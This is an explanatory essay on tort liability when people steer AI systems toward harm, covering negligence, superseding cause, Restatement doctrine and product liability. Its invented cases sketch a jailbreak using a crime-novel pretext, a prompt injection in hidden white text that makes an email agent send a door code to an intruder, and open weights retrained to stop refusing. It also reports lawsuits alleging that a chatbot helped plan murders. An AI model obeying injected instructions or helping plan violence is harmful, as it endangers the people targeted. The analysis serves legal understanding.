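# Liability when third parties steer AI systems toward harm

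## Who can be sued when someone steers an AI system toward harm, and what must the victim prove?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and collect money for it. In the simplest suits, the defendant caused the harm directly, as when a driver looking at a phone hits a pedestrian. Suits over the misuse of AI are more complicated because one person intended the harm and one or more companies built or ran the system that person used. The companies did not want the harm and usually had rules against it. Whether they must still pay depends largely on doctrines that courts developed in earlier cases about guns, cars, taverns and apartment buildings.

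Four parties are relevant to these claims. The developer is the company or person that trains an AI model and makes it available. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or computer code. The deployer is the business or person that puts the model into use, for itself or for its customers. The manipulator steers the system toward harm, and the victim suffers that harm. Three invented cases show how much these parties' positions can vary.

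### Three cases

In the poisoning case, a man asks a chatbot how to kill his business partner. The company has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, but he gets past the refusals by claiming to be writing a crime novel, a type of trick called a jailbreak. The chatbot then helps him choose a poison and plan an alibi. The partner survives with lasting injuries. The manipulator is an ordinary user, and one company is both developer and deployer.

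In the door-code case, a company that manages apartment buildings runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent reads incoming email and sends temporary door codes to visitors and repairers. A stranger emails the company a routine-looking question that includes a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to send him the code for one apartment. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. The agent follows the instruction, and the stranger lets himself in, beats the tenant and takes her laptop. The management company is the deployer, the separate firm that sells it access to the model is the developer, and the stranger, who is a customer of neither, is the manipulator.

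In the worm case, a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its numerical parameters (the "weights"). A programmer downloads it, retrains it until it no longer refuses any request, and has it write a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm ruins the computers of a dental clinic that has never dealt with the developer or the programmer.

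How a model is released affects what its developer can do about misuse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest treatment of negligence law for AI developers so far, explains that a company can watch for suspicious requests, check who its users are and cut off their access if it keeps the model's weights private. These safeguards are imperfect. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest technical skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot detect this or take the model back.

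### Why the manipulator seldom pays

In theory, the victim's strongest claim is against the manipulator. The poisoner, the intruder and the programmer have each committed an intentional tort, a wrong the defendant meant to do. Poisoning and beating are both battery, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines as an intentional harmful or offensive contact with another person. A defendant who acted on purpose is also more likely to owe punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment.

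A victim with a valid claim may still be unable to collect damages. The poisoner may be in prison with no assets, the police may never identify the intruder, and the programmer may live in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. Liability insurance rarely helps because policies usually exclude harm that the insured person intended.

Sometimes the person who manipulated the AI system is dead. In February 2026, an attacker who had used ChatGPT killed eight people and injured dozens in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. Victims and their families sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, for negligence and for aiding and abetting the crime (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). They claim that the company could have prevented the attack (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). OpenAI denies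 that it is responsible for what its users do. By early September, plaintiffs had filed 30 new suits over the shooting, and Harrison Dupré (*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026) put the total number of consumer-harm suits against the company above 50.

Other plaintiffs have brought claims similar to the poisoning case. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that a Pennsylvania woman injured in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court. No court has yet found these allegations true.

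Suing a company does not release the manipulator from liability. A victim can sue several defendants at once, and if more than one is liable, the court applies its state's rules for dividing the damages. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the maker of the model, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task as possible defendants in an AI case.

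### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Most claims against the companies are for negligence, the tort of causing harm by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. A person who stores explosives in a populated area must pay for the damage if they go off, however carefully they were stored. The seller of a defective product can also be liable without proof of carelessness, though it is unsettled whether software counts as a product. If a general rule of strict liability covered misuse, the developer in the worm case would have to compensate the clinic for its computers even if it had tested the model exhaustively and had good reasons for releasing it.

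Ramakrishnan thinks that virtually every court would reject such a broad rule, and gives the example of a model that simply makes sending email much faster, which someone uses to spread malicious software to more computers. A general strict rule would make the developer liable for the added harm, and it is hard to see why it should. The narrower rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, is a more serious possibility. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that courts are slow to add to the list of such activities, and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable under this rule once the dangerous object has left its hands. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who think AI does society some good will probably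 not hold its developers strictly liable.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a tort that another committed. For example, an employer owes damages when an employee crashes a company car on company business, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the driver well. Companies usually become liable for negligence this way, because they act through people. If an employee of the management company set up the door-code agent carelessly, the company is liable for that employee's negligence.

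Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be liable. Several scholars would hold companies liable for whatever their systems do that would be a tort if a human did it. Ramakrishnan objects that this analogy to human employees gives odd results, and his objections fit the invented cases well. If the poisoner lied so convincingly that a careful human assistant would also have helped him, the "employee" would have done nothing wrong. The developer would then escape vicarious liability even if it had neglected to monitor its users. In the worm case, the model was working for the programmer. Calling it the developer's agent would be like holding a charity liable for a tort that a young man it once trained committed while working for someone else.

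The door-code case is harder to classify. An employer is not vicariously liable when an employee pursues an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. Sending codes was the agent's job, but sending this one served only the intruder.

### What the victim must prove in negligence

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must prove every element of the tort. *Torts notes*, a set of teaching materials, lists five: duty, breach, factual cause, scope of liability and damages. Other lists have four. In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court of California combined factual cause and scope of liability into one element. Suppose the tenant in the door-code case sues the management company.

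Everyone has a general legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that this duty is owed to everyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. The management company owed the tenant reasonable care in running a system that could open her door. It is less certain whether the developer owed her a duty, since it never dealt with her and did not decide what the agent would be allowed to do.

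Breach means falling short of that care. The tenant might show that the company let the agent send codes to anyone who asked, without a human check or a list of approved visitors.

To prove factual cause, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The tenant argues that the intruder would not have got in if the company had required an employee to approve each code. Factual cause can be the hardest element to prove in practice, because the companies hold the evidence about what the system did. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a thief uses an AI system to steal a bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

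Scope of liability, which many courts call proximate cause, typically limits a careless defendant's liability to the harms it could reasonably have anticipated. An intruder using a wrongly issued code is the kind of danger that makes loose handling of door codes careless. The company will argue that the intruder's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the liability of an earlier careless party.

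Damage means a loss that the law recognizes, and the tenant's injuries and stolen laptop both qualify. The result might differ if the hidden text had made the agent transfer her deposit to the stranger. Courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for "pure" economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff's person or property. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender relied on it. The lender could not recover from the accountants because it had no special relationship with them.

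This matters for AI because fraud is an obvious use for a hijacked agent. Ramakrishnan calls the gap a "remedial black hole" because a developer could carelessly release a model that goes on to defraud a stranger, and the stranger could recover nothing under ordinary negligence doctrine. He proposes that courts recognize a duty to guard against releasing agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, but for now the existing rule still applies.

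### Judge and jury

In an American negligence suit the judge usually decides whether there was a duty, and the jury decides most of the rest. The Supreme Court of California treats the existence of a duty as a question of law for the court. It leaves causation to the jury as a question of fact, and breach generally goes there too. (In England a judge sitting alone decides all the elements in nearly every negligence trial.)

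Whether a company owed a duty is a separate question from whether it breached that duty. In *Hassaine v. Club Demonstration Services* (2022), a firm that worked inside a Costco warehouse argued that it could not owe a duty covering the whole building. A California appeals court said the firm had confused the two questions. The firm owed customers ordinary care, and the distance between its staff and the hazard mattered to whether it had acted reasonably. The court also held that the firm's contract with Costco, which divided responsibility between the two businesses, did not reduce what the firm owed to customers. By the same reasoning, a contract that puts all responsibility on the management company would not by itself settle what the developer owes the tenant.

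A case about a parked truck divides the questions between judge and jury in the same way. The driver had stopped 16 feet from the nearest traffic lane, and another motorist, probably asleep, left the highway and hit the truck. The California Supreme Court's opinion, quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports and Cases in Brief*, treated the exact distance and the reason the motorist left the road as matters for the jury to consider on carelessness and causation. Neither was critical to whether the truck driver owed a duty, because a judge ruling on duty makes a rule for a category of cases.

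Judges sometimes use that power to keep a whole category of cases away from juries. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though it is foreseeable that some customers will drive badly. AI companies would like similar rulings. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If a judge accepts a no-duty argument at that stage, the suit ends before a jury hears it.

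### Fifty bodies of tort law

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the role foreseeability plays in a judge's decision varies by state. In California, a judge deciding whether a business must protect its customers from criminals weighs how foreseeable the crime was against how burdensome the protection would be. Iowa's courts used to decide whether a duty existed by considering the relationship between the parties, foreseeability and public policy, but in late 2009 they adopted the definition of duty in the Third Restatement of Torts (Smith, 2023). Foreseeability in Iowa now matters mainly to breach and scope of liability, which the Court of Appeals of Iowa (2020) describes as questions generally left for the jury. A defendant there who argues that the harm was unforeseeable will more often have to convince a jury.

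A Restatement is a systematic summary of the common law, the law that judges make by deciding cases. The American Law Institute, a private body, publishes the Restatements, and no legislature enacts them. The Institute addresses them mainly to courts and describes them as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025). The words "might appropriately be stated" give the drafters some room to improve on what courts have held. In the Third Restatement, they used that room to remove foreseeability from the duty question and replace the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023).

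*Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) describes Restatements as "highly persuasive" but not binding, and reports that courts in every American jurisdiction routinely cite them. Some courts still cite the Second Restatement, as the court did in *Ortega*. A Restatement passage is therefore good evidence of how a court might rule, but it becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it.

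Differences between states can decide a case. States have taken very different views of whether a gun manufacturer can be liable for a mass shooting, and van der Merwe and colleagues think the same could happen with AI, with some courts letting a jury decide whether a developer did enough to prevent misuse and others dismissing the suit.

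## When does a later wrongdoer's act end an earlier party's liability?

A company sued over the misuse of its AI system will usually argue that someone else committed the crime. The developer in the poisoning case can point out that the man decided to kill his partner, lied to get past the chatbot's refusals and administered the poison himself. If the court treats his crime as a superseding cause, the developer is not liable, however careless it was.

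Defendants often also argue that they had no duty to protect the victim from other people's crimes. Many courts rely on both lack of duty and superseding cause in the same opinion, although the judge decides duty, while superseding cause, as part of scope of liability, more often goes to the jury.

### The last-wrongdoer rule

Judges once tended to assign responsibility for an injury only to the last person whose wrongful act led to it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the rule with a train engineer who carelessly fails to sound the horn before a road crossing. An inattentive driver pulls onto the tracks, and the train kills him. Under the old rule, the driver's estate could not recover from the engineer or the railroad because the driver's own carelessness came last.

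Suppose instead that the driver had stopped safely, and a second careless motorist had bumped his car onto the tracks. If the engineer had sounded the horn, the driver might have set his emergency brake, which would have held the car in place. The engineer would again escape liability, this time because the second motorist's carelessness was a superseding cause.

The Second Restatement, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, left more room for suits against the earlier wrongdoer. Three of its sections matter here:

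- Under section 302B, an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that another person will deliberately cause harm, even by committing a crime.
- Under section 448, a deliberate wrong or crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. There is an exception if the defendant should have realized that it was creating such an opportunity and that someone might take it.
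- Under section 449, a crime does not end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the things that made the defendant's conduct careless.

The tenant in the door-code case could use all three. Loose handling of door codes is careless because it risks letting in an intruder, so under section 449 the management company could not use the intruder's crime as an excuse.

The comments to these sections limit their scope. People may ordinarily assume that others will obey the criminal law. A defendant must guard against crime if it has a special responsibility to the victim, or if its own act exposed the victim to a high and recognizable risk of crime. *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* (Geistfeld, 2001) lists hotels and guests, landlords and tenants, and carriers and passengers among the relationships that create this responsibility. It also quotes a comment to section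 448 about situations that offer "temptations to which a recognizable percentage of humanity is likely to yield." A crime that results from such a temptation is not a superseding cause.

### Four sections of the Third Restatement

The drafters of the Third Restatement went further. They abandoned the presumption that a deliberate crime ends an earlier party's liability and applied the same test to every later event. Four sections, taken together, produce this result. In the poisoning case they would work as follows:

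1. **Duty (sections 7 and 37).** Under section 7, people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm." Under section 37, people who have not created a risk owe no duty unless a specific affirmative duty applies, meaning a duty to protect someone from a danger one did not create. By offering a chatbot that could help with violence, the developer created some risk, so it owed care to possible victims.
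2. **Breach (section 19).** Conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. A jury could find the safeguards inadequate because users would foreseeably trick the chatbot into helping them hurt people.
3. **Scope of liability (section 34).** The developer must pay only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. If the safeguards were inadequate because they let would-be killers get help, a poisoning planned with the chatbot is one of those harms.
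4. **Division of damages.** The jury assigns a percentage of responsibility to the developer and to the poisoner.

Goldberg and Zipursky summarize the result as a general duty to take reasonable care not to increase the risk that someone else will wrongfully cause physical harm. If a jury finds a defendant careless for failing to prevent a crime, it will rarely conclude that the same crime was outside the scope of the defendant's liability.

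The engineer is now liable in both versions of the crossing accident, because careless driving near a crossing is one reason a silent train is dangerous. The jury divides responsibility between the engineer and whichever driver was also at fault.

A deliberate killing can still end an earlier party's liability, but only if it was too unlikely to count among the relevant risks. Goldberg and Zipursky add to their example a manufacturer that carelessly builds a car that stalls on the tracks. The train's engineer has plenty of time to stop but, in a murderous temper, deliberately runs the driver down. The manufacturer is not liable for the death, just as it would not be liable if a sinkhole had opened and swallowed the stalled car. Under section 34, the reason in both cases is that nobody could reasonably have expected what happened, and the engineer's malice has no separate effect.

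Much therefore depends on what it means to create a risk. Stapleton (2009), in *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, criticizes the drafters for never defining the phrase and infers a definition from their examples. A person creates a risk by an affirmative act that leaves others in more physical danger than they would have faced without it. Driving a car, supplying a product, serving alcohol and giving someone a weapon all count. So does a failure to take precautions, if it is part of a larger course of action. A driver who fails to brake has created a risk because driving is an affirmative act. By the same logic, an AI developer could not avoid section 7 by describing its fault as a mere failure to monitor users.

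Developers have a better argument under the comparison with a world in which the defendant had not acted. The drafters give the example of a shop in a dangerous, isolated neighborhood. Whether the shop creates a risk of crime to its customers depends partly on whether they would have faced an equal risk elsewhere. A developer could argue that the poisoner would have found the same help from a search engine or another chatbot, so its product did not increase the danger to the partner.

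### Is enabling a wrong just ordinary negligence?

The Third Restatement's approach owes much to Robert Rabin, a Stanford law professor who coined the term "enabling torts" in an essay of that name, published in DePaul Law Review's *Judges as Tort Lawmakers* (1999). Rabin collected cases in which courts had held one party liable for carelessly making it easier for another to do wrong. They included suits by victims of attacks in unguarded buildings and a Vermont case about a woman who paid for a car for a relative who was unfit to drive. He saw in these cases a growing willingness among courts to treat such conduct as a form of negligence.

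As Geistfeld explains Rabin's reasoning, criminal penalties and tort damages do not deter wrongdoers who expect to avoid both, a shortfall Rabin called a "deterrence gap." If the law cannot influence the criminal, it can still put pressure on a business that can make the crime harder. The AI cases in which the manipulator is dead, penniless or unidentified fit this argument closely.

Goldberg and Zipursky deny that negligent enabling is a tort in its own right. They argue that a Restatement should describe the law, and that courts have repeatedly refused to impose the general duty described in sections 7, 19, 34 and 37. They do not argue about whether governments should regulate businesses that make crimes easier.

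They test the general duty on everyday examples. In one, a woman agrees to meet a date at a bar that she knows her violently jealous former boyfriend sometimes visits, and the former boyfriend attacks the date. Under the Third Restatement, she could be liable for the date's injuries. In a similar case in 1994, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the defendant as a matter of law. In another example, a website lets users advertise services but does not monitor their transactions. If a customer robs a masseuse who advertised there, the website could also be liable.

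Their strongest evidence comes from suits against party hosts. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest known to drink heavily left a New Year's party with a blood alcohol level probably three times the legal limit. He drove into another car, killing one person and severely injuring three. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the hosts owed the victims no duty, reasoning that a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door." American courts have mostly reached the same result for adult guests. By 1993 only four state high courts had been willing to hold such hosts liable, and legislatures in two of those states had overturned or changed the decisions. Drunk driving after a party is foreseeable, so lack of foreseeability cannot explain these rulings.

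A defender of the Restatement could reply that the hosts had behaved reasonably, so the judges could have accepted a general duty and ruled that nobody had breached it. Goldberg and Zipursky consider this reply for related cases in which crash victims sued cell phone makers for distracting drivers. They point out that the courts spoke of duty and proximate cause. Breach is also normally a jury question, and a plaintiff could try to prove some carelessness, such as selling phones without hands-free kits.

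Goldberg and Zipursky also rely on the rules for careless plaintiffs. About two-thirds of states use "modified" comparative fault, under which plaintiffs recover nothing if their share of the blame passes a set threshold. Suppose a ski resort labels an expert slope as suitable for beginners, and a novice realizes the mistake but skis down anyway for the thrill and is hurt. The novice would probably lose a lawsuit, even though the resort could have foreseen such recklessness. They conclude that a later choice can still outweigh an earlier wrong. These rules support that conclusion less strongly than the party cases do, because it is easier to justify denying money to people who chose their own danger than to an injured bystander.

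### The narrower grounds for liability

Courts sometimes hold one person liable even though another committed the final wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky say these decisions almost always rest on one of three grounds.

**Shared agency** covers people who act together. If one man hires another to attack someone, both have committed battery. Someone who knowingly gives an attacker substantial help has also committed battery. In an illegal street race, both drivers are liable even if only one of them hits a pedestrian. Shared agency also includes vicarious liability.

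**Concurrent negligence** covers conduct that would be dangerous even if nobody else did anything wrong. Suppose a speeding driver crashes into a telephone pole and leaves her car jutting into the road. A second careless driver then hits the wreck and bounces into a pedestrian. Both drivers are liable. Speeding threatens pedestrians whether or not other motorists are careful, so the first driver's wrong can be explained without mentioning the second driver. The silent train is another example.

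Affirmative duties arise from particular relationships. A carrier must protect its passengers, and a prison must take care to keep violent inmates from escaping and hurting the public. Goldberg and Zipursky place a psychotherapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim in the same group, near its outer edge.

In their view, a gun maker's sale to the public fits none of these grounds. The maker is not the shooter's partner and has no special relationship with the shooter or the victim. Careless marketing is dangerous only because someone may misuse the gun, so it is not concurrent negligence either.

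### Three lines of cases

#### *Hines v. Garrett*

In *Hines*, a 1921 Virginia case, a train conductor made a young woman get off at an unsafe place between stops. Strangers raped her as she walked to a station. The court held the railroad could be liable. It acknowledged the general rule that a third person's independent act ends responsibility, but said the rule did not apply where the negligence lay in "exposing the injured party to the act causing the injury."

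Rabin read this as an early acceptance of negligent enabling, and the language is close to section 449 and the later section 34. But Goldberg and Zipursky note that he omitted the next sentence, in which the court relied on a carrier's settled duty to protect its passengers from assaults it has reason to expect. They argue that the railroad would have owed no duty to a woman who was not its passenger. Goldberg and Zipursky's reading is the better one, because later decisions of the Virginia Supreme Court describe *Hines* in the same way.

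#### *Weirum v. RKO General*

*Weirum*, decided by California's highest court in 1975, is harder to classify. A radio station with a young audience offered prizes to the first listeners to find its employee as he drove from place to place, and it announced on the air where he was going. Two teenagers wove through traffic as they chased him toward his next stop, and one cut off another car, causing a fatal crash. The court held the station liable because it was easy to foresee that listeners would drive carelessly to win.

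This reasoning favors Rabin and the Restatement. The station had no special relationship with the dead man, but the court did not require one because the station itself had created the danger. Goldberg and Zipursky see a case of shared agency, much like a street race, and prefer the explanation of Justice Files, an appeals court judge who had voted to uphold the jury's verdict against the station. He wrote that the teenagers "became performers in a show being broadcast live." The high court also said that a shop would not be liable for bad driving by customers hurrying to a sale with limited stock, although that is foreseeable too.

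*Weirum* therefore supports liability for creating a risk of another's wrong, but the station did much more than provide an opportunity, because it repeatedly urged its listeners on. This distinction could matter in suits over chatbots. *Weirum* is closer to a claim that a chatbot's messages encouraged a user toward violence than to a claim that an attacker merely obtained useful facts from one.

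#### Keys left in the car

Courts have decided more cases involving car theft. An owner leaves the keys in a car, a thief takes it and drives badly, and an injured stranger sues the owner. If negligent enabling were ordinary negligence, many of these suits should reach a jury, because theft is the main reason that leaving the keys is careless.

Most states do not allow the typical claim against a careless owner whose stolen car injures someone. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Owner Liability for Stolen Vehicle Chart* (2018) gives the general rule that theft breaks the chain of causation between the owner's carelessness and the injury. Goldberg and Zipursky note that the Third Restatement's drafters found roughly twice as many states barring these claims outright as permitting them. Many other states allow a claim only when the owner ignored an identifiable and unusually high risk of theft.

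In these opinions, courts treat carelessness and duty as separate questions. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the Supreme Court of California accepted that a woman who left her key in a car on a public street had been careless with her own and her husband's property, but held that she had no duty to protect other people from the driving of the thief who stole the car. In 1982, the Utah Supreme Court dismissed a similar claim because the person who left the keys had no duty to pay for the thief's collision and because the thief's bad driving was an independent cause of the damage.

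Special facts can change the result. California's high court later let a jury decide a case about a truck left in a skid-row neighborhood with its key inside. In *Robinson v. Pollard* (1974), a Georgia court declined to follow that decision, calling it contrary to the overwhelming majority view. Utah also made an exception in *Cruz v. Middlekauff* (1996), a suit against a car dealer. According to Snow Jensen & Reece's *Who Is Responsible for an Accident Caused by a Car Thief* (2017), thieves had repeatedly taken cars from the dealer's lot, but the dealer still left keys in the ignitions, with nothing blocking the exit and no security even in the evening. The court let the suit proceed because the theft was foreseeable.

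Other courts have disagreed about very similar facts. In Arizona, a man injured by a stolen car sued the dealer who had left it on an unfenced lot with the key in the ignition. Decades later, a trial judge there relied on that case to rule that the defendants in another stolen-vehicle suit owed no duty, according to the appeals court in *Delci v. Gutierrez* (2012). Florida's rule is more favorable to victims. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (2010) cited two state supreme court decisions recognizing that theft and later collisions are foreseeable when someone leaves keys in an unattended car.

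The two-to-one split supports Goldberg and Zipursky's account of what most courts do. But the minority decisions are hard to explain on their three grounds. The owner has no special relationship with the thief or the victim and takes no part in the theft, and a parked car with a key in it is harmless until someone drives it away. Some states seem to impose the kind of liability Rabin described, especially when earlier thefts should have put the owner on notice.

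### Sales, loans and other ordinary commerce

A general duty to guard against other people's wrongs could reach almost every business. Car dealers know that some buyers will speed, and hardware stores know that some customers are reckless. The Third Restatement addresses this problem in section 7(b), under which a judge may deny or limit the duty of care for a whole category of cases on grounds of principle or policy. Comment h to section 19 recognizes this power for ordinary commerce, such as selling cars.

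Courts have often refused to impose a duty on ordinary businesses. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a Texas case in which the court found that General Motors had no duty to warn its dealers about the danger of selling to an impaired, elderly buyer. Insurers are not liable for issuing policies to people with bad driving records, and banks are generally not liable for financing their cars. An Indiana court rejected a claim against a cell phone company, saying that "it is the driver's responsibility to drive with due care."

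A business's knowledge about a particular customer can make it liable for harm that customer causes. In an opinion by Justice Bacon (2021), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that a gas station owes other road users a duty not to sell fuel to a driver it knows or should know is drunk. But knowledge is not always enough. An Illinois appeals court rejected a claim against a bank that had financed a car for a driver with a history of traffic violations.

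Goldberg and Zipursky treat such rulings as evidence that the general duty does not exist, while the Restatement treats them as exceptions to it. The two approaches may give the same answer for car sales, where courts have already ruled. They are more likely to differ for a new activity such as releasing an AI model, because the starting presumption matters most when there is no precedent.

Some courts doubt that the exceptions are adequate. In *Riedel v. ICI Americas* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement's approach to duty and called it "too wide a leap." The court worried, among other things, that the general duty would make tavern owners liable for their drunken customers, a matter Delaware judges had always left to the legislature. Steenson replies that section 7(b) would have let the court keep its tavern rule. He reports that Indiana and Kansas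 have also rejected the approach, while Nebraska and New Mexico, like Iowa, have embraced it.

English law starts from a presumption against liability. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a company had bought a disused cinema in Scotland and left it empty and unguarded. Vandals started a fire that spread to neighboring buildings. The House of Lords, then the highest civil court for both Scotland and England, rejected the neighbors' claims. Lord Goff, whose opinion English courts have since treated as the leading statement of the law, said there is no general duty to prevent strangers from deliberately causing harm. He allowed exceptions for special relationships and for defendants who create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off, such as fireworks left in an unlocked shed. A victim of AI misuse in England would probably need to show that one of these exceptions applies, and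 whether an AI model counts as such a source of danger is an open question.

### What each view means for an AI developer

Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards, knowing that some users will get help from it in committing crimes. In a court that follows the Third Restatement, the developer probably owes a duty to the people those users may physically injure. It cannot defeat an injured person's claim simply by showing that a criminal made the final decision. The parties would argue about whether better safeguards were reasonable, whether they would have prevented the injury, and how to divide the damages.

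Victims may find it difficult to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the injury. Geistfeld describes the same problem for careless gun dealers. If one dealer turns a buyer away, the buyer can often get a gun elsewhere and commit the same crime, so the dealer's carelessness may not be a cause of the injury. The poisoner might likewise have turned to another chatbot, and the programmer in the worm case might have downloaded a different model. Victims have a better chance if the system gave help that was hard to find elsewhere.

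A court that accepts Goldberg and Zipursky's view could dismiss the poisoning case before reaching any of these issues. The developer was not the poisoner's partner and did not knowingly help him. The injured man had no special relationship with the developer. The weak safeguards were dangerous to him only because someone might misuse the chatbot, so the case does not involve concurrent negligence. The dental clinic in the worm case would face the same obstacles.

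The tenant in the door-code case has a stronger claim against the management company. The company controlled access to her building, and courts often recognize a landlord's duty to protect tenants from foreseeable intruders, so this claim could succeed on either view. Her claim against the separate developer of the model depends much more on which view the court adopts.

Goldberg and Zipursky, who take the narrower view, still accept that state appeals courts can recognize new affirmative duties. The duties they discuss often depend on control over a dangerous person or thing. A developer that keeps its model's weights private retains some of that control, but the developer in the worm case gave it up, so its situation is harder to compare to theirs. In a state that follows their view, the victim must persuade the court to recognize a new duty for AI developers, while in a state whose courts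 have adopted section 7, the developer must persuade the judge to create an exception.

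## When is a maker liable for a product that others misuse?

A victim who cannot persuade a court that a company had a duty to guard against criminals may still be able to sue under product liability, the branch of tort law that deals with injuries from defective products. Every business that sold the product, from the manufacturer to the shop, can be liable, and injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers. If an AI model is a product, the injured man in the poisoning case could argue that the chatbot was defective because a made-up story about a crime novel was enough to get past its refusals.

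### Defective design

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's plan, like a bicycle with a cracked weld. It has a warning defect if the maker left out instructions or warnings that users needed. It has a design defect if the plan is unsafe, so that every unit has the same problem. Suits over misuse usually allege a design defect.

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." Judges and juries compare the two designs by considering how likely and how serious the injuries were, what the safer design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. For example, a plaintiff injured by a saw has a strong case if a ten-dollar guard would have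 kept fingers away from the blade, but a weak one if the guard would have stopped the saw from cutting thick boards.

This comparison is close to a test of whether the maker took reasonable care, as Ramakrishnan observes, although lawyers often call product liability strict. The rules vary by state. Under California's standard jury instructions, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts in some other states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

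Misuse is relevant to whether a risk was foreseeable. Car makers must design for crashes, although crashing is not a car's intended use. But makers need not protect people against every conceivable abuse. The Restatement gives the example of a student who climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when it tips. The chair is not defective, because a maker need not design chairs to serve as ladders.

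A maker can also argue that someone altered the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory bought a plastic-molding machine with a safety gate and cut a hole in the gate to suit its production line. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and into the machine. New York's highest court ruled for the maker, despite evidence that the maker knew what the factory was doing. The court said that makers need not design a product "whose safety features may not be circumvented." Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court let a worker's suit against a forklift maker continue because the maker had designed the overhead guard to come off.

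### Guns and fertilizer

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 gun makers in a federal court in New York. The trial judge dismissed their product liability claims but let a jury hear their other main argument, that the makers had distributed guns so carelessly that many reached the illegal market. The jury found 15 makers careless but awarded damages against only three, to a young man who had survived a shooting and to his mother.

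On appeal, the federal court asked New York's highest court whether the makers had owed the victims a duty, and the state judges unanimously said no. They reasoned that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. The makers had no special relationship with the shooters or the victims, and any duty would have extended to thousands of potential plaintiffs. A gun typically passed from the maker to a licensed distributor, then to a retailer, and often through several later buyers or a thief before anyone used it in a crime. The plaintiffs also had no evidence of how much careless distribution had added to the danger from guns in general. The guns themselves were not defective, the court remarked, and if anything the trouble was that they worked too well. It left open whether a duty might arise on different evidence. (Congress has since given gun makers a separate statutory shield.)

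The fertilizer suits came closer to alleging a design defect. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the public agency that owned the World Trade Center sued companies whose fertilizer was allegedly used in the 1993 truck bombing there. It argued that the companies could have used additives to make the fertilizer much harder to detonate. The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the fertilizer was safe when it left the factory and that the bombers had turned it into something else by combining it with other chemicals. The agency could point to only a few earlier fertilizer bombings, most of them abroad, and the court did not think these made the attack foreseeable. The court also treated the bombing as a superseding cause.

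*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. According to the plaintiffs, ICI had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate labeled as fertilizer. A wholesaler resold it to a farm cooperative in Kansas, where one of the bombers bought it under a false name. The product liability claim failed under Oklahoma's consumer-expectation test because the ordinary consumer of fertilizer is a farmer, and the product was no more dangerous than a farmer would expect.

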